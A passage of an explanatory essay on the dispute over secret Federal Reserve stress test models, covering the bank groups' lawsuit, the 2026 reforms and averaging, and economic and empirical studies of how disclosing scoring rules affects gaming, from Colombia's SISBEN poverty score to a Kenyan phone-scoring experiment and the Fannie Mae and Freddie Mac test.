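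The argument for public comment would still hold if the Board's model underestimated losses on commercial property. Academics and advocates of stricter regulation would have as much reason as the banks to want to see the model, and secrecy shuts them out too. The argument about hidden errors holds for the same reason, provided that people outside the banks actually read the models.

The argument about appeals is only partly right. It is unfair to hold a bank to a mistaken figure that it cannot contest. But a bank will appeal only when its buffer seems too high, so a better appeals process could lower buffers over time but not raise them, which is the effect Barr expects from public comment.

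The argument about steadier requirements doesn't depend on who benefits, because steadier requirements need not be lower. But the Board can reduce swings without publishing any equations, for example by averaging results over several years. The claim that stress tests reduce lending to small businesses supports disclosure even less, because if it is correct, the Board could lower requirements and still keep its models secret. The plaintiffs take this claim from a 2018 comment letter by the US Chamber of Commerce, which cites three economic studies.

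After the Board agreed to publish its models and scenarios, the trade groups still complained that it would keep "inordinate discretion" over the scenarios, according to SIFMA's *Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios Improve Transparency, But Leave Key Questions*. Limiting that discretion would make requirements easier to predict, but Barr objects that it would also make the test easier to game.

### From the lawsuit to the final rules

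The plaintiffs filed their motion for summary judgment in March 2025 and asked for a ruling by 31 October, in time to change the 2026 test. The court never reached the merits. In May, the two sides asked it to pause the case while the Board wrote new rules. It agreed on 27 May, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page on the lawsuit, *Bank Policy Institute v. Federal Reserve*. The plaintiffs said that the Board was making a good-faith effort to make the test comply with the law, the ABA Banking Journal reported. On 1 October, both sides asked for a further extension.

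On 24 October 2025 the Board voted six to one to seek comment on the models, which it published for the first time. It also sought comment on the framework for designing scenarios, new guides for some scenario variables, the proposed 2026 scenarios and the models used to generate them, according to a staff memo (Federal Reserve, 2025). Bowman said that publication would strengthen due process and make the test more reliable.

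The Board extended the comment period on the models by a month, to 21 February 2026. It then ran the 2026 test with models largely unchanged from the year before. The plaintiffs had asked the court to prevent new capital requirements based on models that had not been through public comment. The 2026 test could have led to such a requirement, but the Board avoided imposing one by freezing buffers until 2027.

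The freeze still left banks subject to the old models, because the frozen buffers came from earlier tests that used them. It also meant that good results could not immediately lower banks' buffers. Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that in the June 2026 test, the banks' aggregate capital fell by less in the hypothetical recession than in any test since the 2020 reform, but their buffers stayed the same.

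The Board adopted two final rules on 30 September 2026, again by six votes to one. They closely follow the 2025 proposals, according to a Chinese news report by 鲍, in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, which sets out the main provisions:

- The Board will invite public comment every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models.
- The worse of two yearly market shocks will count for banks with large trading operations.
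- From 2028, a bank's buffer will depend on the average of its two latest annual results, if it took part in both tests.

The Board chose to start averaging in 2028 so that the calculation would use only models that reflect public comments. It also updated the scenario design framework and the test calendar, and separately asked for comments on improving its model of non-interest income, which includes fees. Public comments had some effect on the final text, and Bowman said beforehand that two new provisions came from them, according to *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* (Campbell, 2026).

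Barr cast the only vote against. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official at Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, was also unconvinced. 鲍 reported that Appel, like Barr, thinks the Board should use the test to find weaknesses in banks and stop using it to set capital requirements.

The plaintiffs had obtained most of what they wanted. On 3 December 2026 they told the court they were dropping the case (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*). According to CFi.CN's *美联储压力测试透明度提升 银行资本规划空间扩大* (2026), they said the Board now disclosed the models' variables, equations and coefficients before the test, and that averaging had reduced the swings in requirements. They still wanted changes to the non-interest income model, including its treatment of credit card rewards and investment banking.

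The plaintiffs withdrew, so no court decided whether a regulator may set a binding capital requirement with a secret model. The case put pressure on the Board but set no precedent for other agencies that use unpublished scoring rules.

### How averaging reduces the swings

Averaging alone could plausibly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements, as the Board expects the rules to do. Suppose a bank's results in three successive years are x₁, x₂ and x₃. Without averaging, its buffer changes in the third year by x₃ − x₂. With averaging, it changes by

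(x₃ + x₂)/2 − (x₂ + x₁)/2 = (x₃ − x₁)/2

If the results vary at random around a steady level, the gap between x₃ and x₁ is typically as large as the gap between x₃ and x₂, so the typical change in the buffer is half what it was. The calculation is the same when the models are secret, so a fall in volatility after 2028 would not show that disclosure had made the requirements more stable.

Averaging also makes the buffer slower to reflect a real change in risk. If a bank takes on riskier loans and its result rises from 3% to 5% and stays there, its buffer will be 4% after the first higher result and 5% after the second.

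### What the Board did not estimate

The Board forecasts that total capital requirements will stay roughly the same. That forecast is hard to judge without an estimate of how much capital could be lost to gaming, which Barr said was missing from the 2025 proposal.

Such an estimate would have to compare the speed of gaming with the speed of correction. The earlier bank has $100 billion of loans, half in types for which the model projects a loss of 8% and half in types for which it projects 4%. The true loss rate is 6% for all of them. If the bank can move $5 billion a year from the first half to the second, its projected losses fall by $0.2 billion each year while its actual risk stays the same. The total reduction will be $0.4 billion if the Board corrects the model after two years, and $2 billion if the correction takes ten.

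The Board would therefore need to know how large its models' errors are, how quickly banks can change their portfolios, and how long a correction takes under the new procedure. It could not learn this from the 2026 test, because it had frozen the buffers and mostly used the old models. The first buffers based on models that banks could study in advance are due in 2027.

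## The case for partial disclosure: economic models of secrecy

Until those buffers take effect, nobody can observe how banks respond to published models that set their capital requirements. Economists have instead worked out how a self-interested bank, pupil or borrower would respond under stated assumptions. In their models, disclosure encourages gaming, but secrecy can discourage conduct that the evaluator wants. Which harm is greater often depends on how much the graded party stands to gain or lose.

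### Announcing what is on the exam

Lazear (2006) asks in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* when a teacher should tell pupils exactly what a test requires. Suppose a syllabus has 100 topics and the exam covers 10 of them. Learning a topic takes a pupil 1 unit of effort, and the pupil gets a reward worth 20 for each tested topic they know.

If the teacher keeps the 10 topics secret, each of the 100 topics has a one-in-ten chance of appearing. The expected reward for learning a topic is 2 and the effort is 1, so the pupil learns them all. If the teacher announces the 10 topics, the pupil learns only those.

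With a reward of 5, the expected reward for learning a topic under secrecy is 0.5, which is less than the cost, so the pupil learns nothing. If the teacher announces the topics, learning each of the 10 earns a certain reward of 5, and the pupil learns all 10.

In general, suppose the exam covers a fraction q of the topics, the reward is R and the cost is c. Secrecy motivates the pupil if qR exceeds c, while an announcement does so whenever R exceeds c. In the example, secrecy is better for rewards above 10 and an announcement is better for rewards between 1 and 10.

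The school in the opening example had 200 hours to fill regardless of what the ministry announced, so disclosure changed only how it used them. Here the pupil can also give up, which gives secrecy a disadvantage it didn't have in that example.

Suppose the reward is 20 again, but some pupils in the class need 3 units of effort to learn a topic. Under secrecy they learn nothing, because the expected reward for learning a topic is only 2, while their classmates learn everything. Secrecy still produces more learning in total if more than a tenth of the class can learn with less effort. Lazear concludes that a teacher should announce the exact requirements to pupils who need more effort to learn.

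The teacher can also partly disclose the exam topics. With the reward at 5, suppose the teacher publishes a list of 40 topics and promises to draw the 10 exam topics from it. Each listed topic has a one-in-four chance of appearing, so learning it brings an expected reward of 1.25. The pupil learns all 40, compared with none under secrecy and 10 under full disclosure. A list of more than 50 topics would be too long, because the expected reward for each topic would fall below the cost of learning it.

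All this depends on the teacher being unable to raise the reward. If the teacher could raise it from 5 to 11, secrecy would make the pupil learn the whole syllabus, and the teacher would not need to announce anything. The same reasoning applies to Lazear's comparison with speeding. Hidden patrols deter drivers on every road if the expected fine is large enough. If it is too small, drivers ignore the risk, and the police do better to announce where they will be, so that drivers at least slow down there.

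### A regulator that knows less than the bank

The teacher in Lazear's model knows what good conduct is, since every topic is worth learning, but a bank regulator often doesn't know whether a particular investment is sound. The regulator may therefore punish a bank for a good decision, and fear of such punishment can make banks too cautious.

Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams study this problem in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, which the Journal of Finance published in 2023. They consider one regulator and one bank, which chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. Events happen in this order:

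1. The regulator commits to a pass mark and to a policy on what it will reveal.
2. The bank learns what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis. The regulator's model produces an imperfect estimate of the same value.
3. The regulator reveals the estimate, part of it or nothing, as it promised.
4. The bank chooses an asset.
5. The regulator runs the test. The safe asset always passes, and the risky one passes if the estimate reaches the pass mark. A bank that fails has to switch to the safe asset and bears a cost.

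The bank prefers the risky asset whatever it would be worth in a crisis, because other people bear part of the damage. Suppose the safe asset always pays $1, while the risky one pays $2 in normal times and less than $1 in a crisis. There is a 10% chance of a crisis, in which a bank short of cash would cost the rest of society $8.50. The bank expects to earn 88 cents more from the risky asset than from the safe one if the risky asset would be worth 80 cents in a crisis, and 82 cents more if it would be worth only 20 cents. The expected damage to others is 85 cents, so on average society gains 3 cents in the first case and loses 3 cents in the second.

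If the regulator reveals its estimate, the bank knows whether it will pass. If it does not, the bank has to weigh the chance of passing, p, and invests only if

p × (gain from passing) ≥ (1 − p) × (cost of failing)

A bank with a better asset is more likely to pass, so secrecy deters banks with bad assets first. But it can also deter some banks with good assets.

### Gaming under disclosure, over-caution under secrecy

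The following numbers are invented, but they follow the logic of Leitner and Williams's model. Suppose 200 banks are each considering a different risky asset. Society gains 1 from each good asset that a bank holds and loses 1 from each poor one. The banks know which kind they have. The regulator has only its model, which gives each asset a score from 1 to 4:

| Model's score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
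| Good assets | 8 | 17 | 20 | 55 |
| Poor assets | 25 | 50 | 10 | 15 |

The pass mark is 3. If the regulator reveals the scores in advance, every bank whose asset scores 3 or 4 invests. These banks hold 75 good assets and 25 poor ones, so society gains 50. The 25 banks with poor assets are gaming the test, because they invest even though they know the model has overrated their assets.

If the regulator keeps the scores secret, a bank with a good asset has a 75% chance of passing and a bank with a poor one has a 25% chance. Suppose failing costs a bank as much as it would gain by passing, so it invests only if its chance of passing is at least 50%. All the banks with good assets invest, and 75 of them pass. The banks with poor assets choose the safe asset. Society gains 75, so secrecy is better than disclosure.

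But suppose failing costs a bank four times as much as it would gain by passing. The bank now needs an 80% chance of passing to make investing worthwhile, and even a good asset doesn't offer that. No bank invests, and society gains nothing. Disclosure would be better, since it would still yield 50.

Leitner and Williams say banks may fear failure this much because investors might sell their shares, because they would have to redo their capital plans, or because managers would lose their reputations. They also cite a 2016 study suggesting that uncertainty about mortgage regulation led banks to cut mortgage lending. The study supports the idea that uncertain rules make banks cautious, but it doesn't measure the effect of secret stress test models.

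The 2020 draft also applies the model to dividends, where the safe choice is to keep cash in the bank and the risky one is to pay it to shareholders. Disclosure can lead a bank to keep too little cash, and secrecy can lead it to keep so much that managers waste some. The dispute between Barr and the Board majority over management buffers is about much the same thing.

### An easier test instead of disclosure

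A regulator that finds banks too cautious can lower the pass mark instead of revealing information. If the mark in the example falls from 3 to 2, a good asset has a 92% chance of passing and a poor one a 75% chance. Banks that need at least an 80% chance will invest in the good assets and avoid the poor ones. Society gains 92, nearly the maximum of 100.

Leitner and Williams prove that this works in general. If secrecy does worse than full disclosure of the regulator's estimates at the pass mark that is best under disclosure, it must be deterring too much good investment. The regulator can then lower the mark until the bank invests only when society would want it to. More of this investment passes the test than before, so the regulator does better than it could under full disclosure.

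This result should make both sides of the stress test dispute uncomfortable. If secrecy makes banks hold back, as they complain, that is an argument for lower requirements under secret models. Barr could accept the secrecy but opposes weaker requirements.

The result depends on the regulator being free to choose the pass mark. Suppose a law fixes the mark at 3 and banks invest only if they have at least an 80% chance of passing. Society gains nothing under full secrecy and 50 under full disclosure, but it gains 75 if the regulator warns only the banks whose assets score 1. A bank that receives no warning then knows that its asset scores at least 2. If the asset is good, this raises the bank's chance of passing from 75% to 82%, so it invests. If the asset is poor, the chance is only 33%, so the bank does not invest.

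The regulator also loses this freedom if it must apply one mark to very different banks. Suppose half the banks will invest at a 10% chance of passing, and the other half only at 95%. Under secrecy, no pass mark does better than 3, at which the bold banks invest in everything, the timid ones invest in nothing, and society gains 25. Disclosure at the same mark raises the gain to 50, because every bank then knows whether it will pass and its attitude to failure no longer matters.

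The final version of the paper gives more weight to what an easier test can achieve than the early work did. In the 2017 draft, Leitner and Williams presented their results mainly as a challenge to secrecy, stressing cases in which the regulator doesn't know how much a bank fears failure, or in which failing a bank harms society as well as the bank. The published *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* says that an easier test can solve the problem of over-caution, and then considers why a regulator might still want to disclose something.

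### Cutoff disclosure

Some banks are too bold for secrecy to deter them, which is the reason to disclose something. Suppose a bank loses only a quarter as much by failing as it gains by passing, so it invests if its chance of passing is at least 20%. At a pass mark of 3, a poor asset has a 25% chance of passing, so secrecy deters no bank. Society gains 50, the same as under disclosure.

The regulator could raise the pass mark to 4. A poor asset would then have only a 15% chance of passing, so banks would avoid poor assets, and the 55 good assets that score 4 would pass. But the regulator would reject the 20 good assets that score 3, even though assets with that score are more likely to be good than poor.

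It does better by keeping the mark at 3 and telling each bank only whether its asset scored 4. A bank that hears "yes" is certain to pass, so it invests whether its asset is good or poor. That adds 55 good assets and 15 poor ones, a net gain of 40. After a "no," a good asset has a 44% chance of passing and a poor one only 12%, so the banks with poor assets stay away. The 20 good assets that score 3 pass. The total gain is 60, compared with 55 for the harder test and 50 for full disclosure.

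Under a cutoff rule, the regulator reveals only whether its estimate falls above or below a chosen line. The regulator accepts some gaming by banks that hear good news in order to make the others more careful. The published *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* finds that such disclosure can be worthwhile if banks have a large appetite for risk, or if capital shortfalls are not very costly to society, in which case the gaming that follows good news does less damage.

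A regulator could also raise the penalty for failing, for example with fines. Leitner and Williams note that if it could do so without limit, it could keep the model secret, pass almost every bank and still come arbitrarily close to the ideal outcome. Raising the penalty is like raising the reward in Lazear's example. Partial disclosure is therefore useful only when the regulator can't freely adjust its other tools.

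It also requires the regulator to keep its promise. A regulator that sees a score of 4 would be tempted to answer "no", because that would scare off the banks with poor assets while the banks with good ones still invested. But if banks expected this, they would learn nothing from a "no" and the policy would fail. Leitner and Williams think a regulator can plausibly commit itself in an annual test. If it can't, it may have to choose between full secrecy and full disclosure.

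### Single-peaked disclosure

A cutoff rule is the best "monotone" rule, meaning one where the regulator divides the possible estimates into consecutive ranges and tells the bank which range its asset is in. The regulator can sometimes do better by giving the same message for very high and very low estimates.

An extended version of the example adds 100 terrible assets, each of which reduces society's gain by 2 if a bank holds it. Of these, 60 score 1, 35 score 2, 3 score 3 and 2 score 4. Banks still need only a 20% chance of passing. Under the cutoff rule, two banks with terrible assets learn that they scored 4 and invest, so society's gain falls from 60 to 56.

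Now suppose the regulator tells each bank either "your score is 1 or 4" or "your score is 2 or 3":

- **1 or 4.** A terrible asset has only a 3% chance of passing (2 out of 62), so the bank stays away. Banks with good and poor assets invest, and 55 good ones and 15 poor ones pass.
- **2 or 3.** A terrible asset has an 8% chance and a poor one has a 17% chance, so those banks stay away. The banks with good assets invest, and 20 pass.

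The gain is again 60. As the score rises from 1 to 4, the message first makes banks more cautious and then less so, which is why this kind of rule is called "single-peaked". It works because a bank with a terrible asset knows it is far more likely to have scored 1 than 4.

A supervisor seems unlikely to use such a rule, because the Board would have to explain in public why it had deliberately mixed its best and worst estimates, and some banks with good assets would invest because of a message that covered a failing score. Still, the rule shows that the best partial disclosure isn't always a simple point between secrecy and transparency.

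### What this implies for the Federal Reserve

Daniel Tarullo, a former Federal Reserve governor, suggested that the Board would have to raise minimum capital requirements materially if it published its models. In the example, whether disclosure requires a harder test depends on the chance of passing that banks need. If they need an 80% chance, the best pass mark rises from 2 under secrecy to 3 under disclosure. If they are bolder and need only a 20% chance, it falls from 4 to 3. Secrecy deters bolder banks only if the test is hard, so a regulator that gives up secrecy may have less reason to set a hard test.

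The Board majority expects publication to make the models more accurate, but greater accuracy doesn't consistently favour either policy. It makes secrecy more effective, because a bank with a bad asset becomes more likely to fail the test. It also reduces the harm from disclosure, because the regulator makes fewer mistakes for banks to exploit. In one numerical example with a fixed pass mark, Leitner and Williams mixed the regulator's signal with random noise. Secrecy was better when the noise had a weight between 7% and 66%, and disclosure was better outside that range.

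They also address Barr's concern that banks would neglect their own models. If a bank has to pay to learn its asset's true value, it will pay only when the regulator's estimate is secret, which supports Barr. But the bank might have a cheaper option, such as a model that only predicts whether it will pass. Secrecy could then lead it to spend money on guessing the official result while learning little about its real risks, an expense that disclosure would avoid.

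The Board's older form of partial disclosure, which showed how its models treated hypothetical loan portfolios, gave banks a reason to copy those portfolios, since banks knew more about how the test would treat them than about others. Many banks might then hold similar loans, which is one of the dangers that secrecy was meant to prevent.

These results come from a model with a single risky asset and a test that a bank either passes or fails. The Federal Reserve's test covers whole balance sheets, and since 2020 a worse result has led to a larger capital buffer, with no single pass mark. A bank that slightly misjudges the Fed's models now has to hold only slightly more capital, so it may have less reason to avoid a good investment. This weakens the argument that secrecy makes banks too cautious, though a bank still can't calculate how much capital the investment will require.

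Leitner and Williams also assume that the bank already knows everything relevant about its asset, so it can learn nothing from the regulator except how it will be graded. In a job-market paper, Zhao (2023) instead assumes that the bank is better at measuring its own asset but the regulator is better at judging economic conditions. The bank may then learn about real risks, as well as about the test, if the regulator reveals its assessment. Leitner and Williams's model leaves out this benefit.

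### Keeping the weights uncertain

A party can also game an evaluation by working only on the part it finds easiest. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, study an employer who wants a worker to put effort into two tasks. The worker knows which task is easier, but the employer doesn't. The employer can announce how much each task will count or leave the worker uncertain.

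Suppose a teacher has ten hours to divide between reading and arithmetic, and finds arithmetic slightly easier to teach. If the school announces a bonus of $50 an hour for either subject, the teacher can spend all ten hours on arithmetic and receive $500. Suppose instead that the school will toss a coin at the end of term to decide which subject earns $100 an hour and which earns nothing. Ten hours of arithmetic will now earn either $1,000 or nothing, while five hours of each will earn $500 for certain. The average bonus is the same, but a teacher who dislikes risk will divide the time much more evenly.

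The teacher may not divide the time evenly. With six hours of arithmetic and four of reading, the bonus will be either $600 or $400, and the school may have to offer more on average to make up for that risk. Ederer, Holden and Meyer find that uncertain weights lead to more balanced effort but impose more risk on the worker for the same total effort. Uncertainty is more likely to be worthwhile if the employer badly needs both tasks done and the worker only slightly prefers one of them.

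The result depends on the worker's dislike of risk. A teacher who cared only about the average bonus would still spend all ten hours on arithmetic, even with the coin toss. Banks that fear a bad test result may behave like the cautious teacher and prepare for several kinds of recession. But an evaluator can sometimes get balanced effort without uncertainty. If the school announced that the bonus would depend on whichever subject received fewer hours, the teacher would have to teach both. The Federal Reserve's new rule, which counts the worse of two market shocks, works similarly.

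### When applicants guess wrong

Secrecy can also make the evaluator's decisions less accurate. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair, Eilat and colleagues, 2021) shows this for classifiers, rules that sort people into groups such as accepted and rejected borrowers. People who don't know the rule may try to infer it from what happened to others, then change their own data to fit their guess.

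Suppose a lender gives each applicant a credit score, and those whose true score is at least 60 will repay. Every applicant can add up to 10 points without becoming more creditworthy, for example by moving money between accounts, but no one adds more than seems necessary. If the lender publishes a pass mark of 70, everyone with a true score of 60 or more can reach it and nobody else can. Many applicants game the score, but the lender makes no mistakes because the pass mark allows for this.

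Now suppose the lender hides the mark, and applicants wrongly conclude from their friends' experience that it is 65. Applicants with true scores from 60 to 64 raise their scores to 65 and stop. Those with scores from 65 to 69 think they have already passed and do nothing. The lender rejects both groups, although all of them would have repaid.

Lowering the mark to 65 doesn't solve the problem. Applicants with true scores from 55 to 59 also raise their scores to 65, so the lender can't distinguish them from applicants who started between 60 and 64. Ghalme and colleagues call the extra errors that result from hiding a classifier the "price of opacity". They identify conditions under which this price is positive, meaning that the owner would make fewer errors by publishing the rule.

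In this example, the harm depends on applicants having a rough but inaccurate idea of the rule. If they knew the exact mark, secrecy would make no difference. If they knew so little that they didn't try to game the rule, the lender could set a secret mark of 60 and again make no mistakes. Before 2025, large banks were probably between these two cases, since they knew the general structure of the stress test models but not the coefficients.

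The example also relies on every applicant being equally good at gaming. The lender can cancel out the gaming by raising the mark by 10 points only because every applicant can add 10 points to their score. If some can add 20 and others none, no single mark will separate those who will repay from those who won't.

### Publishing the rule but relying on it less

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2022) considers what an evaluator should do when people differ in their ability to game. In the model, the evaluator publishes the rule but gives the data less weight than would seem justified. People then gain less from a higher score, so they put less effort into raising it, and their scores are more informative.

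A simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose a ministry wants each school's funding to match its quality, but sees only a score:

score = quality + b × skill at gaming

Here b is the weight that the ministry puts on the score, so a school games more when the score matters more. The ministry sets funding equal to b × score. If quality and skill at gaming are unrelated, and each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the average squared gap between quality and funding is

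(1 − b)² + b⁴

The first term is the error from giving real quality too little weight, and the second is the error from rewarding gaming. If b is 1, the total error is 1, which is as bad as ignoring the scores. A ministry that took the amount of gaming as given and chose the best weight for the resulting scores would settle on a weight of about 0.68, with an error of 0.32. If it commits to a weight of 0.59, the error falls to 0.29, because schools game less.

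The ministry has to commit in advance to how much weight it will give the scores. Once schools have submitted more honest scores, it will be tempted to give those scores more weight so that it can fund schools more accurately. If schools expect it to do that, they will go back to gaming.

For the stress test, this approach would mean publishing the models but changing a bank's buffer by less than the change in its projected losses. In the first section's example, a bank saved $1 billion of capital by moving into loans whose losses the models underestimated. If only 60% of a change in projected losses counted, the bank would save $0.6 billion and have less reason to move. But a bank that actually became riskier would also face a smaller increase in its requirement. Barr's plan to stop using the test to set buffers would go further by reducing the weight to zero in most cases. In the ministry's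 calculation, zero is too low because it ignores all the information about quality in the scores. Whether it is too low for banks depends on how much of the difference in their test results reflects gaming.

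## What happened when scoring rules became known

To choose a sensible weight, the ministry in the last example needs to know how much schools will game their scores, and it can't learn that from theory. It needs to compare how people behave when they know the scoring rule with how they behave when the rule is secret. Researchers have made this comparison in Colombia, where the government released a formula partway through a national survey, and in Kenya, where they ran an experiment that disclosed the rule to some participants but not others.

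### Colombia's poverty score

In 1994 Colombia began a Census of the Poor, known as SISBEN, to decide who qualified for welfare programmes. Interviewers asked each family about its housing, utilities, schooling and income, and a computer program turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families that scored 47 or less could get subsidized health insurance. The national government wrote the questionnaire and the program, but each municipality ran its own interviews and processed the answers.

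Sometime after July 1997, the national planning agency explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million urban residents interviewed between 1994 and 2003. Honest interviews should produce a smooth spread of scores, so they looked for a sudden drop in the number of families just above 47. Their estimate of the drop, which would be zero for a smooth spread, changed abruptly in 1998:

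| Year | Drop at the threshold |
|---|---|
| 1994 | 0.03 |
| 1995 | 0.08 |
| 1996 | 0.08 |
| 1997 | 0.02 |
| 1998 | 0.87 |
| 1999 | 1.21 |
| 2000 | 1.42 |
| 2001 | 1.68 |
| 2002 | 1.57 |
| 2003 | 1.55 |

Colombia's 1999 recession could have pushed more families below the threshold of 47. But Camacho and Conover found no drop at that score when they applied the formula to separate household surveys from 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had a reason to cheat. They also found no sign that municipalities had switched to interviewing poorer neighbourhoods.

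In most cases the recorded scores matched the recorded answers, so whoever cheated had usually changed the answers and let the program calculate the score. About 415,000 people belonged to families whose results were almost identical to those of another family in the same municipality and month. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with half of respondents in a 1993 national survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day and gave them all a score of 31.

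Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that officials and others changed the scores of three million people, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified. They estimate that this cost about 7% of the health and social security budget.

The formula's release probably caused much of this, but the study has no control group because officials throughout the country received the formula at about the same time. Families were also learning how the system worked. At first, many thought an interview was enough to qualify, and some mayors held unusually many interviews just before elections. Once families understood they needed a low score, politicians had more reason to provide one, so some cheating might have followed even if the formula had stayed secret. Camacho and Conover (2011) treat the timing of interviews as strategic and the later changes to scores as corrupt.

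Municipalities also had the scoring program from the start, so an official could presumably have found a qualifying set of answers by trial and error, but the pamphlet made that unnecessary.

The Colombian case is a poor guide to what banks would do, because the officials who learned the formula also controlled the records. They could exploit the formula just by changing an entry on a form, whereas a bank that learns a coefficient has to buy or sell something to benefit from it, unless it is willing to falsify its data.

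### A randomized test in Kenya

Some lenders in Kenya decide whom to lend to by analysing how applicants use their phones. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, built an app that worked in a similar way and recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi to install it. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so they paid participants for appearing to have a given characteristic. One weekly challenge offered up to 1,000 shillings, roughly $10, if the app classified the user as having a high income.

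The researchers randomly assigned participants to a hidden or a revealed rule. All participants knew the characteristic and the reward, but only those with a revealed rule saw how much each call or text message would earn or cost them and could use a calculator in the app to try out different behaviour. The standard income rule paid about 0.6 cents for each outgoing call and deducted 0.4 cents for each outgoing text.

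In earlier weeks the researchers had paid people to change one behaviour at a time, to find out how hard each was to manipulate. They assumed that changing a behaviour by d units costs a person ½αd², where a larger α means that the behaviour is harder to change. If the rule pays β per unit, the person gains

βd − ½αd²

which is largest when d = β/α. The estimated α was 0.591 for outgoing calls and 0.035 for outgoing texts, so the same reward would change a person's texting about 17 times as much as their calling.

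Björkegren and colleagues used these estimates to design a second, "robust" rule, whose weights should be most accurate after people have responded to them. Frankel and Kartik's ministry did the same with a single score, but the robust rule reduces each weight according to how easy that behaviour is to fake. It cut the deduction for an outgoing text from about 0.4 cents to 0.1, but left the payment for a call almost unchanged.

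The table gives the typical error in dollars, averaged over challenges based on income, intelligence and overall phone activity. The average payment was about $3.

| | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $4.00 | $4.93 |
| Robust rule | $3.80 | $4.31 |

Revealing the standard rule raised the error by 23%. Replacing a hidden standard rule with a revealed robust one would raise it by only 8%, which Björkegren and colleagues treat as an upper limit on how much error transparency adds. But the robust rule was also more accurate than the standard one when both were hidden, and revealing it raised its error by 13%.

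These percentages are uncertain, since each of the four averages is based on 216 to 252 weekly observations. In the income challenge, people who saw the standard or robust rule made about 12 more calls a week and sent 16 fewer texts, as the rules encouraged, but both changes could be due to chance. People who didn't see the rule made fewer calls and sent more texts, the opposite of what would have made them look rich. Those changes could also be due to chance, but they are what we would expect if participants had guessed wrongly, like the loan applicants in the previous section.

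The rules were also weak predictors. A standard rule based on three phone behaviours explained only about 2% of the variation in income and less than 1% of the variation in intelligence. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much accuracy a good rule would lose. The stakes were a few dollars a week, and a bank that could save $1 billion of capital would try harder. But the experiment also gave people a calculator to help them game the rules, which few evaluators would do.

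Making more calls doesn't make anyone richer, so any response to the income rule was gaming. But a bank's response to published models could be partly real improvement if the models correctly identify the loans that would lose most in a recession.

The experiment's method may be more useful to a regulator than its percentages. Björkegren and colleagues used only the estimated costs of manipulation to predict that transparency would increase the error by at most 4% across all the challenges. This was about half the increase they later observed, but they made the prediction without disclosing the actual rule. They also asked 177 people, including economists and survey staff, how much Kenyans would change each behaviour if paid to do so. The costs implied by the answers were too low on average but had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs. The Federal Reserve could have asked traders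 and loan officers similar questions about banks' portfolios before it published its models.

### The stress test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed

Barr cites the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as a warning that published models "ossify". The two companies buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee payment to investors. A 1992 law required their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), to set a capital requirement using a stress test and to disclose the whole model. OFHEO published the scenarios, equations and coefficients.

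The test took effect in 2002, and both companies reported more capital than it required in each of the 24 quarters to June 2008. In September 2008 the government judged them insolvent and took control. They eventually received $187.5 billion from the US Treasury.

In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) reconstructed the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had estimated the model's coefficients from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated them. By the end of 2007, about 2% of the companies' loans were defaulting over a two-year period. The model predicted about 0.5%, even when Frame and colleagues used actual house prices and interest rates.

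One reason was that small down payments had become much more dangerous. In data from before 2000, borrowers who had financed more than 90% of a home's price were about four times as likely to default as those who had financed less than 60%. In data from 2001 to 2008, they were 16 times as likely. Re-estimating the model every quarter would have roughly halved its errors after 2006. Frame and colleagues improved the forecasts further by adding credit scores, local unemployment and whether the borrower had documented their income. The original test never revealed a shortage of capital, but with these changes it would have revealed one about a year before the companies failed.

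The scenario was also too mild. It assumed that house prices would fall 11% from their peak, but they fell 18%. It also assumed that prices would rise for the first ten quarters, when new mortgages become increasingly likely to default. With the actual path of prices and the improved model, the test would have shown the shortage at the end of 2006. The test also covered only loans the companies already held or guaranteed, so it left out the loans they would add in 2007 and 2008, which contributed most to their failure.

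None of these faults required the companies to exploit their knowledge of the model, so a secret model with the same coefficients and scenario would have made the same mistakes. Publication may have contributed by making the model harder to revise, since OFHEO would have had to amend a formal rule. Frame and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason OFHEO left the model unchanged. But OFHEO made technical amendments to the rule in December 2006, so the procedure didn't prevent every change.

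The companies bought more loans without full income documentation during the housing boom, which could be a sign of gaming because the model ignored whether borrowers had documented their income. But such loans were becoming common across the whole market. The companies also had little to gain from a better test result, because they faced a separate minimum requirement that was usually higher. Freddie Mac's stress test requirement was below 2% from 2003 to 2007, while its fixed minimum was between 3% and 4.5%, so lowering the stress test requirement would not have reduced the total it had to hold.

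The better evidence of gaming involves interest rates. The law specified two scenarios, one in which the ten-year interest rate rose sharply and one in which it fell sharply. In OFHEO's version, the rate finished moving within a year and then stayed constant for nine more. In *Transparency and Model Evolution in Stress Testing*, Flannery (2019) cites the economist Jaffee's 2003 argument that the companies could use hedges to pass this test while taking on other kinds of interest rate risk. For example, a hedge that paid out in those two scenarios might do little if rates rose slowly for three years and then fell. Such hedges resemble the macro hedges that some banks later bought.

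Even if Jaffee was right, this gaming doesn't explain the collapse. The companies lost $232 billion of capital between 2008 and 2010, and $181 billion of that came from their guarantees on home loans. The case supports Barr's warning that published models can become outdated, but it is weak evidence for his warning about gaming.

### How much banks could predict

The harm from publishing the Federal Reserve's models depends on how much gaming was prevented by keeping them secret. If banks could already predict their results, they may not have learned much from the equations.

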